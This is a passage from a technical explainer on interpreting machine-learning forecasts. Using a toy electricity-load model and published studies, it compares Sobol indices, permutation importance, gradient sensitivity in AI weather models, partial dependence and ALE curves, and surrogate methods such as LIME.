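| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| T | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| W | 0.143 | 0.286 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.857. The remaining 0.143 comes from the interaction between heat and the working day, which the total indices include under both T and W. An analyst who doesn't know the formula can therefore detect an interaction from the gap between an input's first-order and total indices.

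The first-order index helps in choosing which input to measure first, because it is the share of the forecast's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's value and nothing else. Only the total index can justify ignoring an input. For example, if heat raised the forecast by 100 MW on working days and lowered it by 100 MW on days off, its first-order index could be zero even though it affected every forecast.

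When a model has many inputs, analysts can't try every combination, so they estimate the indices from random samples. For temperature's total index, they draw pairs of days that differ only in temperature. Half the average squared difference between the paired forecasts estimates the index's numerator. For the first-order index, they draw pairs that share only their temperature and use the covariance of the forecasts. The usual scheme uses two basic samples plus one mixed sample per input, so three inputs and samples of 1000 days require 5000 model runs.

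The shares add up because the inputs are independent. Suppose instead that a hot day always followed a high peak, so that L = 1200 occurred only with T = 10 and L = 1000 only with T = 0. The variance would be 6875, and the first-order indices of L and T would both be 0.818, since knowing one reveals the other. Their total indices would both be zero, because neither can vary once the other is fixed. Under the usual interpretation, the first-order indices would mean that each input explains about four fifths of the variance, while the total indices would mean that the analyst could ignore either.

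The shares also depend on the range the analyst assigns to each input. If the grid's two values of L were 1000 and 1100 instead of 1000 and 1200, L, T, W and the interaction would each account for a quarter of the variance, even though the model would be the same. A Sobol index therefore has little meaning unless the analyst states the assumed distribution of the inputs. It also does not show whether an input raises or lowers the forecast.

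### Permutation importance

Sobol indices need only a model and a distribution of inputs. Permutation importance also needs the actual outcomes, because it measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. García-García and colleagues trace it to Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. The procedure is short:

1. Run the trained model on records with known outcomes, preferably ones held back from training, and compute the average squared error.
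2. Shuffle one input's column, so that each day receives some day's value of that input at random. Leave the other columns and the outcomes as they were.
3. Run the same model on the altered records, without retraining it, and compute the error again.
4. Record the rise in error as the importance of that input. Repeat with new shuffles, average the results, restore the column and move on to the next input.

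Suppose the load model's error on the eight grid days is zero before any shuffling. When the analyst shuffles L, each day has an even chance of receiving the wrong value. A wrong value puts the forecast off by 100 MW, a squared error of 10,000 MW², so the expected squared error rises by 5,000 MW². A wrong temperature causes the same error on working days but none on days off, so the expected rise is 2,500 MW². A wrong value of W matters only on hot days, so the expected rise is also 2,500 MW².

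These are exactly twice the unnormalised total indices of 2500, 1250 and 1250. Shuffling replaces an input with an independent draw from its distribution, and the squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is, on average, twice its variance. Random variation in actual demand wouldn't change this, since it adds the same amount to the error before and after shuffling.

If a model is imperfect, an input can have a Sobol index above zero but no permutation importance. Suppose a load model has wrongly learned to add 30 MW on odd dates. The date influences half of all forecasts, so its Sobol index is above zero. But on new records its permutation importance is zero on average, because adding 30 MW is as wrong on randomly chosen days as on odd ones. On the training records, where odd dates may by chance have had higher demand, the date could look useful. A developer looking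 for spurious patterns should therefore compare the two measures, and someone deciding which data to keep paying for should look at importance on held-back records.

Importance for accuracy is also an average over days, so it is a poor guide to any single forecast. On the grid, today's peak is twice as important as temperature. But on the hot working day, resetting either one lowers the forecast by the same 100 MW, and on a day off, temperature has no influence. A drawback of shuffling real records is that it creates combinations of inputs that could never occur.

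### Tracing a storm back to its starting conditions

Derivatives are most useful for models with an enormous number of inputs. AI weather models are neural networks that take the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predict its state a few hours later. One of them, SFNO, has 73 variables at every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, or about 75 million inputs, so changing them one at a time would take 75 million forecasts.

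Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes for training a neural network, finds all the derivatives of one chosen output in a single backward pass. It does this by multiplying the slopes of successive steps. In the load model, for example, the slope of the forecast two days ahead with respect to today's peak is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues applied this to cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010, in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025). They ran SFNO for six steps, or 36 hours, computed the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, and took its derivative with respect to every initial input. They compared these derivatives with those that Doyle and colleagues had computed in 2014 using an adjoint, a program that propagates small changes backwards through a linearised physical model.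 Adjoints are hard to write, whereas SFNO's derivatives took minutes to compute on one ordinary processor.

The two sets of maps looked very similar. Both showed the greatest sensitivity to moisture in a narrow filament from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture there, and less on either side, meant stronger winds in the Bay of Biscay a day and a half later. The maps also shared an S-shaped pattern for the north-south wind. When the researchers lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive regions moved west, as expected for weather that travels east.

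The researchers also changed the starting state in proportion to the slopes. The largest changes were about the size of typical measurement errors (1 metre per second for wind, 1 °C for temperature). This raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². Reversing the changes lowered it by about as much, so the slopes were a good approximation for changes of that size.

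SFNO's forecast also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere that, as far as the researchers know, don't affect low-level wind 36 hours later. It depended heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, which partly masked the influence of the other variables. The researchers compared the two models' patterns by eye because the models differed in resolution, variables and starting data. The comparison is good evidence that the network had learned some real links for this storm, but it can't show how many of the network's 75 million slopes are right.

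### Accurate forecasts with the wrong slopes

Measuring the agreement requires a physical model and a network that describe the same system in the same variables. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built such a test from a simulated fluid heated from below and cooled from above. They trained four kinds of network on 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. All four forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps.

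The researchers then compared each network's slopes with those of a matching adjoint, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The most accurate network, IFactFormer-RB, averaged about 0.8. The second most accurate, a Swin Transformer, averaged about 0.3, no better than the least accurate of the four. The Swin Transformer's slopes correctly predicted how its own forecasts would respond to small changes, but those responses were physically wrong. Training optimizes for correct forecasts and constrains the slopes only indirectly.

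Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found something similar in a much smaller system, the three equations that Edward Lorenz used in 1963 to demonstrate chaos. Their network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in unseen data, yet its slopes could be furthest from the true ones where it forecast best, so a good test score gives little assurance that the slopes are right.

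Most real applications have no adjoint to check the slopes against. Chen and colleagues relied on weaker evidence for a network that predicts El Niño. The slopes were robust to leaving out individual events, predicted the network's response to larger changes, and matched known precursors such as weakening trade winds. They call this consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation.

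Baño-Medina and colleagues hope to use AI models for forecasts beyond about five days, where the linear approximation behind an adjoint usually fails. But backpropagation also gives the slope at only one starting state, and the slope may be different at the next. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) measures this variation in a climate model, for five settings of a simulated intervention and twelve starting states a week apart. Treated as a vector, the five slopes from a single starting state lay 5.5 degrees from the average direction for 7-day runs and 41 degrees for 28-day runs. All the slopes were positive at 7 and 14 days, but at 28 days eight of the twelve starting states gave a negative slope for at least one setting.

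Smooth long-range slopes may also indicate a fault in the model. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow into large differences. A network without it could produce smooth sensitivity maps for a date when the real atmosphere would respond chaotically.

### Correcting a heatwave forecast with hindsight

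Slopes can also guide changes to a forecast's starting point. In June 2021 a record heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of North America. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) computed the derivative of the forecast error of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, with respect to each number in the starting state. They moved every number slightly in the direction that reduced the error and repeated the process many times. The 10-day error over the region fell by more than 90 per cent. Huawei's Pangu-Weather model improved by a similar amount when started from the adjusted state. The method requires a record of the actual weather, so it is used to study a forecast after the event.

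Correcting a forecast by adjusting its inputs doesn't show that the original measurements were slightly wrong. In the load example, suppose the peak after the hot working day turned out to be 1180 MW instead of the forecast 1200. Lowering L by 40 MW would correct the forecast, but so would lowering T by about 1.06 degrees, or leaving the inputs alone and changing the model's constant from 500 to 480. The slopes give the size of each correction but don't show which one matches what went wrong.

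Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, started eight AI models from the adjusted state and found that their accuracy varied widely. In 1000 runs of one of them, NeuralGCM, they found that more than one starting state can lead to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that the adjustments may work by cancelling errors in the model.

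Vonich and Hakim's later results support this. Over 732 starting times, adjusted states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, but the average improvement in Pangu-Weather never exceeded 21 per cent. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) compared corrections to the starting state with corrections to GraphCast itself on 36 dates. The network was corrected by adding to its weights a correction with relatively few adjustable numbers. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the error by 79 per cent, adjusting only the network reduced it by 76 per cent, and adjusting both reduced it by 80 per cent.

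Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the adjusted states alone improved GraphCast by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather by 21 per cent. Without it, the improvements were 79 and 14 per cent, so much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. The remaining improvement may still reflect errors common to both models. Vonich and Hakim earlier took such experiments as evidence that the weather is predictable further ahead than people thought, but they now doubt that interpretation.

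## Effect curves, and the trouble with correlated inputs

Sobol indices and permutation importance measure how much an input matters, but they don't show whether it raises or lowers the forecast, or at which values. Effect curves show this by plotting the forecast against one input. They are simple to draw when the inputs are independent, as they are on the grid. In real records the inputs are correlated, and some curves then depend on forecasts for days with combinations of inputs that never occur.

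### Partial dependence and individual curves

Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001. For temperature, the curve is

PD(t) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(Lᵢ, t, Wᵢ)

where i runs over the n days in the records. The analyst sets the temperature of every day to the same value t, leaves today's peak and the type of day alone, runs the model on all the altered days and averages the forecasts. Repeating this for a series of temperatures gives the curve. On the grid, it rises from 1050 MW at 20 °C to 1100 MW at 30 °C.

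That rise of 50 MW doesn't occur on any actual day. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), which is to skip the averaging and plot f(Lᵢ, t, Wᵢ) separately for each day. They named the results individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The eight grid days produce four different ones:

| Day | Forecast at 20 °C (MW) | Forecast at 30 °C (MW) | Rise (MW) |
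|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1000, day off | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| L = 1200, day off | 1100 | 1100 | 0 |
| L = 1000, working day | 1000 | 1100 | 100 |
| L = 1200, working day | 1100 | 1200 | 100 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 1050 | 1100 | 50 |

Averaging can hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1000 cases in which one input raised the outcome by 5 per unit when a second input was positive and lowered it by 5 per unit when the second input was negative. They trained boosted trees on these cases. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, while the curves for individual cases formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

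When the curves start at very different heights, differences in shape are hard to see. The analyst can subtract each curve's value at a common point, such as 20 °C. In the load example, this leaves a flat line for days off and the curve T² for working days. The analyst can also plot the slopes, which are the same for all days if the input has no interactions. Neither plot shows which input is responsible for an interaction, so the analyst has to colour the curves by one candidate after another. In a random forest for house prices in Boston, colouring by the number of rooms showed that in districts with larger homes, predicted prices rose with the age of the homes, while in other districts they fell.

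### When hot days follow high peaks

In the earlier example, hot days always follow a peak of 1200 MW and cool days always follow a peak of 1000 MW, while whether a day is a working day is independent of both. The records therefore contain only four kinds of day. The forecast is 1000 MW for both kinds of cool day, and 1100 MW and 1200 MW for the two kinds of hot day.

The simplest curve averages the forecasts at each temperature. It rises from 1000 to 1150 MW, but today's peak accounts for 100 of those 150 MW. A regression of demand on temperature alone would overstate the effect of temperature in the same way. Partial dependence still gives the correct 50 MW for the load formula, but half of the days it uses are hot days after a low peak or cool days after a high one, which have never occurred.

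The load formula gives sensible forecasts for those days because it is known to be right. A trained model may not, since other formulas fit the four recorded kinds of day equally well. One leaves out temperature and adds 100 MW on working days after a peak above 1100 MW. Another leaves out today's peak and uses 1000 + 10·T + T²·W.

| Model | Partial dependence: rise from 20 to 30 °C (MW) | Permutation importance of L (MW²) | Permutation importance of T (MW²) |
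|---|---|---|---|
| Load formula | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Formula without temperature | 0 | 12,500 | 0 |
| Formula without today's peak | 150 | 0 | 12,500 |

This is the Rashomon effect in an extreme form, and which curve the analyst sees depends on the training algorithm's habits.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou warn in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that drawing each individual curve only over temperatures that occur with that day's peak, then averaging the curves, can attribute one input's effect to another. In the load example, this method reproduces the plain average, which rises by 150 MW.

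### Accumulated local effects

To handle correlated inputs, Apley averaged small differences between forecasts instead of the forecasts themselves. He introduced the resulting curves, which he called accumulated local effects (ALE), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), later published with Zhu.

1. Divide the range of temperatures into intervals, usually with the same number of days in each.
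2. For every day in an interval, run the model with the temperature moved to the interval's upper edge and again with it moved to the lower edge. Keep the day's other inputs as they were, and subtract the second forecast from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the temperature t. Then shift the whole curve so that its mean over the records is zero.

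As a formula, with z₀, z₁, … for the edges, nₖ for the number of days in interval k, and c for the shift:

ALE(t) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(Lᵢ, zₖ, Wᵢ) − f(Lᵢ, zₖ₋₁, Wᵢ)] − c

The first sum covers the intervals up to t, and the second covers the days in interval k.

Suppose the records contain every temperature from 20 to 30 °C, and today's peak stays close to 1000 + 20·T. Days between 24 and 25 °C then have peaks of about 1090 MW. Raising the temperature of one of these days from 24 to 25 °C adds 25 − 16 = 9 MW to the forecast on a working day and nothing on a day off, or 4.5 MW on average. The term 0.5·L cancels because both forecasts use the same peak. The ten one-degree steps add up to 50 MW, whereas the plain average still rises by 150 MW. None of the steps requires a forecast for a 30 °C day after a peak of 1000 MW.

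The method needs data at intermediate temperatures. With only the four kinds of day, the single interval would be ten degrees wide, and the analyst would run the model on the same impossible days as before. Narrow intervals don't help if today's peak follows temperature exactly, because the analyst then can't separate the two effects using the records. If the intervals are too narrow, each contains too few days for a stable average.

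Apley tested partial dependence and ALE curves on 200 simulated cases with two nearly equal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome of x₁ + x₂². For a regression tree with 100 leaves, partial dependence was badly wrong at low values of both inputs, while ALE came close to the true line for x₁ and parabola for x₂. He then added noise to the outcome and trained small neural networks on 50 new datasets. Their cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about the highest that the noise allowed, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless, while the ALE curves were close to the truth every time. A test score from the same data can't be used to detect this problem, because the data contain no cases where the two inputs differ substantially.

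ALE also needs fewer model runs. It takes two per record, whereas partial dependence takes one per record for every point on the curve. On census data for 30,162 people, a curve took about nine seconds with ALE and nine minutes with partial dependence. The two methods gave nearly identical curves for those data. Molnar's warning in *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* that partial dependence "cannot be trusted" with correlated features is therefore best read as a reason to check the curve, which may still be right.

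When correlated inputs also interact, partial dependence and ALE may give different results without either being wrong. Suppose half of all days are working days, but the share is 10 per cent below 25 °C and 90 per cent above it. Partial dependence applies the overall share at every temperature and gives a rise of 0.5 × 100 = 50 MW. ALE applies the local shares and gives 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 75 = 70 MW. Apley found a similar difference for the product of two correlated inputs and doubted that a separate effect of either input means much. He recommended plotting the pair together.

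### What shuffling does to a flexible model

Permutation importance has the same weakness, because shuffling one column breaks its link with the others. Hooker and colleagues point out that if a medical model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Their main experiment used an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. All were independent except the first two, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained linear regressions, random forests and neural networks on 2000 cases and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the inputs in order of weight. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the two correlated inputs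 above the other three inputs with a weight of 1, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly, so the error occurs only with both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

A smaller experiment shows why the forests made this mistake. The outcome was the first input plus noise. The second input had no effect on the outcome, but its correlation with the first was 0.9. The 200 training cases lay along a diagonal band, while the shuffled cases filled the whole square. A tree forecasts by averaging the training cases that fall into the same box as the new one. In an empty corner of the square, the box has to stretch to one end of the band, and the average may come from cases where both inputs are very different from those of the new case. Shuffling the irrelevant input therefore changed the forecasts and made it look important. The neural networks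 failed in a different way, as networks trained on fresh samples of the same data disagreed widely outside the band.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the relationship in the data, so they treat forecasts for input combinations with no data as errors. For someone auditing a model in service, those forecasts are part of its behaviour. If a broken thermometer starts sending random readings, the model will receive combinations absent from its training data, and ordinary permutation importance estimates the resulting loss of accuracy.

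### What the remedies measure

Hooker and Mentch had called an earlier version of the paper *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The later version recommends two changes, separately or together. Conditional permutation draws new values of an input only from those that are plausible given the other inputs. In the load records, this means shuffling temperatures only among days with the same peak and the same type of day. Refitting removes the input, or replaces it with noise, and trains a new model. For the load formula and the four kinds of day, the rises in squared error are:

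| Method | L (MW²) | T (MW²) | W (MW²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Removing the input and refitting | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |

Conditional permutation measures how much the existing model relies on information that only one input provides. It gives zero for L and T, as the total Sobol indices did, and would also do so for the two rival formulas. Refitting measures how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by never having the input, which a utility needs to know before it cancels a weather subscription. But the result describes the data and the training method, and the existing model might depend heavily on an input that a new model could do without. The figures for W differ by a factor of two because shuffled values add noise.

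Dropping both inputs because of the zeros would be a mistake, since the best possible forecast without L and T has a squared error of 6,250 MW². Hooker and colleagues recommend removing correlated inputs together as well as one at a time, because the separate figures don't measure their joint importance.

The choice of method can change the conclusions drawn from real data. In a random forest predicting hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high in importance under ordinary permutation but low when the researchers shuffled it and retrained the forest.

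Refitting alone isn't always enough. Hooker and colleagues added inputs that were correlated with the real ones but had no further information about the outcome, then tested whether they improved the forecasts. A sound test at the 5 per cent level should wrongly show an improvement about 5 per cent of the time. When the replacements were ordinary shuffled values, the error rate was often far higher, even though the researchers retrained the model. Replacements that preserved the correlations brought it back to about 5 per cent. The researchers therefore regard conditional replacement followed by refitting as close to a gold standard. This requires a second model, either of the outcome or of how the inputs depend on each other, and the latter is hard to build when there are many inputs.

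Researchers are still working on alternatives. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives importance scores from ALE, on the grounds that ordinary and conditional measures often differ drastically and both have serious faults. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues propose conditional measures and a restricted form of ALE, and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

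### Uncertainty bands

An effect curve is an estimate, but analysts often plot it without an uncertainty band. Such a band can represent several kinds of uncertainty, which *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) separates. The narrowest band treats the model as fixed and covers only the error from averaging over a limited number of records. For the load formula and a random sample of 100 days, the partial dependence rise of 50 MW has a standard error of about 5 MW, because the share of working days varies from sample to sample. A wider band also covers differences between models trained on different samples. To compute it, the analyst retrains the model several times and uses the spread of the curves, with a correction whose assumptions often fail in practice. Filling in missing values adds more error.

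Some models produce many plausible forecasts for each case without being retrained. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025) uses one such model, Bayesian additive regression trees, and draws partial dependence bands from the quantiles of its forecasts. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) instead averages the partial dependence curves of all models whose accuracy is close to the best, then resamples those models to get an interval. For the three formulas that fit the four kinds of day, this approach would combine rises of 0, 50 and 150 MW, and the analyst would at least see that the records don't determine the effect of heat.

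A narrow band is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only how much the models disagree. Neural networks whose predictions scatter in regions without data would produce a wide band, but random forests tend to make the same mistake there each time, so their curves could agree closely and all be wrong.

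## Surrogate models: imitating the black box with something simpler

To build a surrogate model, the analyst fits a simple model to the black box's outputs, then interprets the simple model in place of the black box. A surrogate covers all the inputs at once, whereas an effect curve describes one at a time. A global surrogate imitates the black box over all its data, while a local surrogate does so only around a single forecast.

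### Imitating the whole model

The procedure for a global surrogate works with any black box:

1. Choose a set of cases, such as the training records, and run the black box on each of them.
2. Choose a readable type of model, such as a linear formula or a small tree.
3. Fit it to the black box's forecasts, leaving the actual outcomes aside.
4. Compare the two models' forecasts, preferably on cases held back from the fitting.

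The last step measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it imitates. A common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f is the black box's forecast, g is the surrogate's and f̄ is the average of f. A perfect imitation has an R² of 1, and a surrogate that always gives the average has an R² of 0.

In the load example, let each input be "on" (1) if it has its actual value and "off" (0) if it has its baseline value. A linear formula fitted to the eight forecasts of the grid, all with equal weight, is

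g = 975 + 100·(L on) + 50·(T on) + 50·(W on)

This is the earlier linear regression rewritten for on/off inputs, so it again gives 1175 MW for the hot working day instead of 1200. Its R² is 0.857, which may seem high given that it is off by 25 MW on all eight days. The remaining 0.143 of the variance comes from the interaction. The decision tree with five questions would have an R² of 1.

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the black box, not how accurately it forecasts demand. If actual demand on the hot working day turned out to be 1175 MW, the surrogate's forecast would have been exactly right and the black box's 25 MW too high, but the surrogate would still be wrong as an explanation of the black box. A surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces all the black box's mistakes, including any rule like the one about asthma and pneumonia.

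A surrogate can also have high fidelity without using the same inputs as the black box. For example, when hot days always follow high peaks, the rival formula that leaves out today's peak, L, has an R² of 1, but its reader would wrongly conclude that the black box ignores L. Only a test on unusual days, such as a hot day after a low peak, would reveal the difference.

### LIME

A simple model that can't imitate a black box everywhere may still imitate it well near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a widely used method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a case x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

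Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over altered versions z of the case, and z′ is a list of which parts of the case are on or off in each version. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and the width σ determines how fast it shrinks. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the original version, it rules out any formula with more than K inputs. The algorithm has five steps:

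1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
2. Create thousands of altered versions by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on each version.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original.
5. Select K parts using the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit a linear formula to them by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

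With 5000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. For a large image network it took about ten minutes.

LIME can expose faults that a test score does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and it was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the two subjects.

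To check whether the explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that people can read directly and that used at most ten words per product review. LIME's ten-word lists included more than 90 per cent of the words that the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right inputs in such models, but the test didn't check the size of the coefficients.

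To give the user a view of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues explain many cases and choose a few to show. Their algorithm gives more weight to inputs that appear in many explanations, then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation covers the most total weight among inputs not yet shown. The user sees a varied set of local explanations but still has to generalise from them.

### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

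The load example has only eight combinations of on and off, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. The only remaining choice is how quickly the weights fall with distance from the hot working day. The table gives the linear fits for three choices.

| Weighting | Constant (MW) | L (MW) | T (MW) | W (MW) | Forecast for the hot working day (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases equal | 975 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1175 |
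| Weight divided by four for each input switched off | 936 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 1196 |
| Only the explained day and the three cases one change away | 900 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1200 |

The coefficient for heat is 100 MW multiplied by the weighted share of working days, because heat has no effect on days off. That share is one half with equal weights, four fifths in the middle row, and approaches 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks. The fit in the bottom row matches its four cases exactly, but its constant implies a forecast of 900 MW for the baseline day instead of 1000 MW. This fit counts the interaction twice, as resetting one input at a time did.

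Heat matters half as much as today's peak, four fifths as much or equally, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Each result is correct for its own neighbourhood, and the black box gives no reason to prefer one. None of the three fits shows that heat matters only on working days.

LIME's default width for tabular data is large, and it grows with the number of inputs, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). Under the paper's formula, a sample that differs from the explained case in every input still has about half the weight of one that differs in none, so the result is closer to a global surrogate than the word "local" suggests.

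### What LIME's coefficients mean

For tabular data, the default version of LIME divides each input's range into four bins with equal numbers of records. It draws 5000 samples, choosing the bin for each input independently, and marks an input as "on" if its sampled value falls in the same bin as its value in the case being explained. Because the inputs are drawn independently, the samples include unrealistic combinations, as in ordinary permutation.

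Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for those values. When the neighbourhood is very wide, an input's coefficient reduces to the average forecast for samples inside the explained case's bin minus the average for samples outside it. With two bins per input on the load grid, the temperature coefficient is 1100 − 1050 = 50 MW, as in the fit with equal weights.

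Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME gives an input the model doesn't use a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that for a linear model LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. But the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into. If one bin for temperature begins at 28 °C, then with other inputs equal, LIME gives the same explanation at 28.1 and 33 °C but may give a completely different one at 27.9 °C. For models made of trees, which divide the data into boxes, they also found artefacts that can mislead the reader.

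Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), analysed a simplified version of LIME and found problems even for linear models. In one experiment the model was 10·x₁ − 10·x₂, so both inputs mattered equally, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When the researchers reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient dropped to about zero. They advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients. They also proved that the surrogate's forecast for the explained case generally differs from the model's, however many samples LIME uses.

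*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for LIME's explanations of text models and finds that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth image models, the coefficient LIME gives a patch is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, a measure based on the model's slopes.

### Different explanations from one run to the next

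When a case has dozens of parts, LIME can't try every combination, so it samples them at random, and different samples can give different explanations. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured this in *GLIME* on 100 pictures from the ImageNet collection. They ran LIME ten times on each picture and compared the 20 most important patches from each run using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At the default width for images, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2000 samples, which means two lists of 20 shared about 11 patches.

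Tan and colleagues traced the problem to tiny weights. The default width for images is 0.25, and under their formula a version with one patch switched off has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. With half of 20 patches off, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random sampling switches off about half the patches, so nearly all the samples have almost no effect on the fit. With weights this small, LIME's penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients towards zero. In the load example, the same width, 5000 samples and a penalty of 1 would shrink an effect of 100 MW to about 0.007 MW. For the ImageNet pictures, the surrogate's R² was close to zero.

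Their remedy is to draw nearby samples more often instead of giving distant ones a low weight. In the middle row of the load table, this means switching each input on with a probability of 0.8 and fitting the formula without weights. With enough samples the result is the same as LIME's, but it settles with far fewer samples. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. But taken literally, their formula at a width of 0.25 switches off a patch only about once in nine million draws. Almost all of several hundred samples would then be unaltered copies of the picture, so the explanations could be stable without showing anything about the model. Another version avoids this by adding random noise to the picture, which also removes the need to choose a colour for missing patches.

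Earlier repairs had other drawbacks. One replaced random samples with groups of similar training records. This makes the result repeatable, but it may not describe the model near the explained case. Another used statistical tests to decide how many samples were enough, but took much longer to compute. Others trained a separate network to measure closeness or accounted for correlations when drawing samples.

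Stability is necessary, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. The three fits to the load model involve no chance, so each would be the same in every run, yet their results for heat differ.

### Imitating forecasters

To imitate a forecaster that works from a series' own past, the analyst first needs a collection of its forecasts. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) obtains them by backtesting. It gives the forecaster the data up to some past date, records its forecasts for the following period, then extends the data and repeats the process. It then describes each date by inputs a person can understand, such as last week's sales, the average of recent values, the month and holidays. Finally, it trains XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, to predict the recorded forecasts from these inputs.

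Boosted trees are not readable themselves, so this surrogate needs its own explanation. Raykar and colleagues use Shapley values, which an efficient algorithm can compute for trees. Errors can therefore enter both when the surrogate imitates the forecaster and when the Shapley values summarise the surrogate.

They tested six forecasters on five series, including jeans sales, US unemployment and bicycle rentals. For the naive method, which repeats the last value, the surrogate's forecasts differed from the originals by at most 2 per cent on average. For Prophet, which adds up trend, seasonal and holiday effects, the difference was between 6 and 19 per cent. The difference was largest, between 12 and 21 per cent, when the forecaster was itself an XGBoost model, the kind that most needs explaining.

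The explanations were right for forecasters whose workings Raykar and colleagues knew. For example, when a forecaster repeated the value from the same week of the previous year, the explanation gave the most importance to sales 52 weeks earlier. They also slightly altered each series and measured the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the attributions. For explanations of single forecasts, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.95, but for global explanations it was never above 0.45 and sometimes zero. The global scores were low even for the simple forecasters, whose explanations Raykar and colleagues judged correct, so the low scores may be partly due to the measure.

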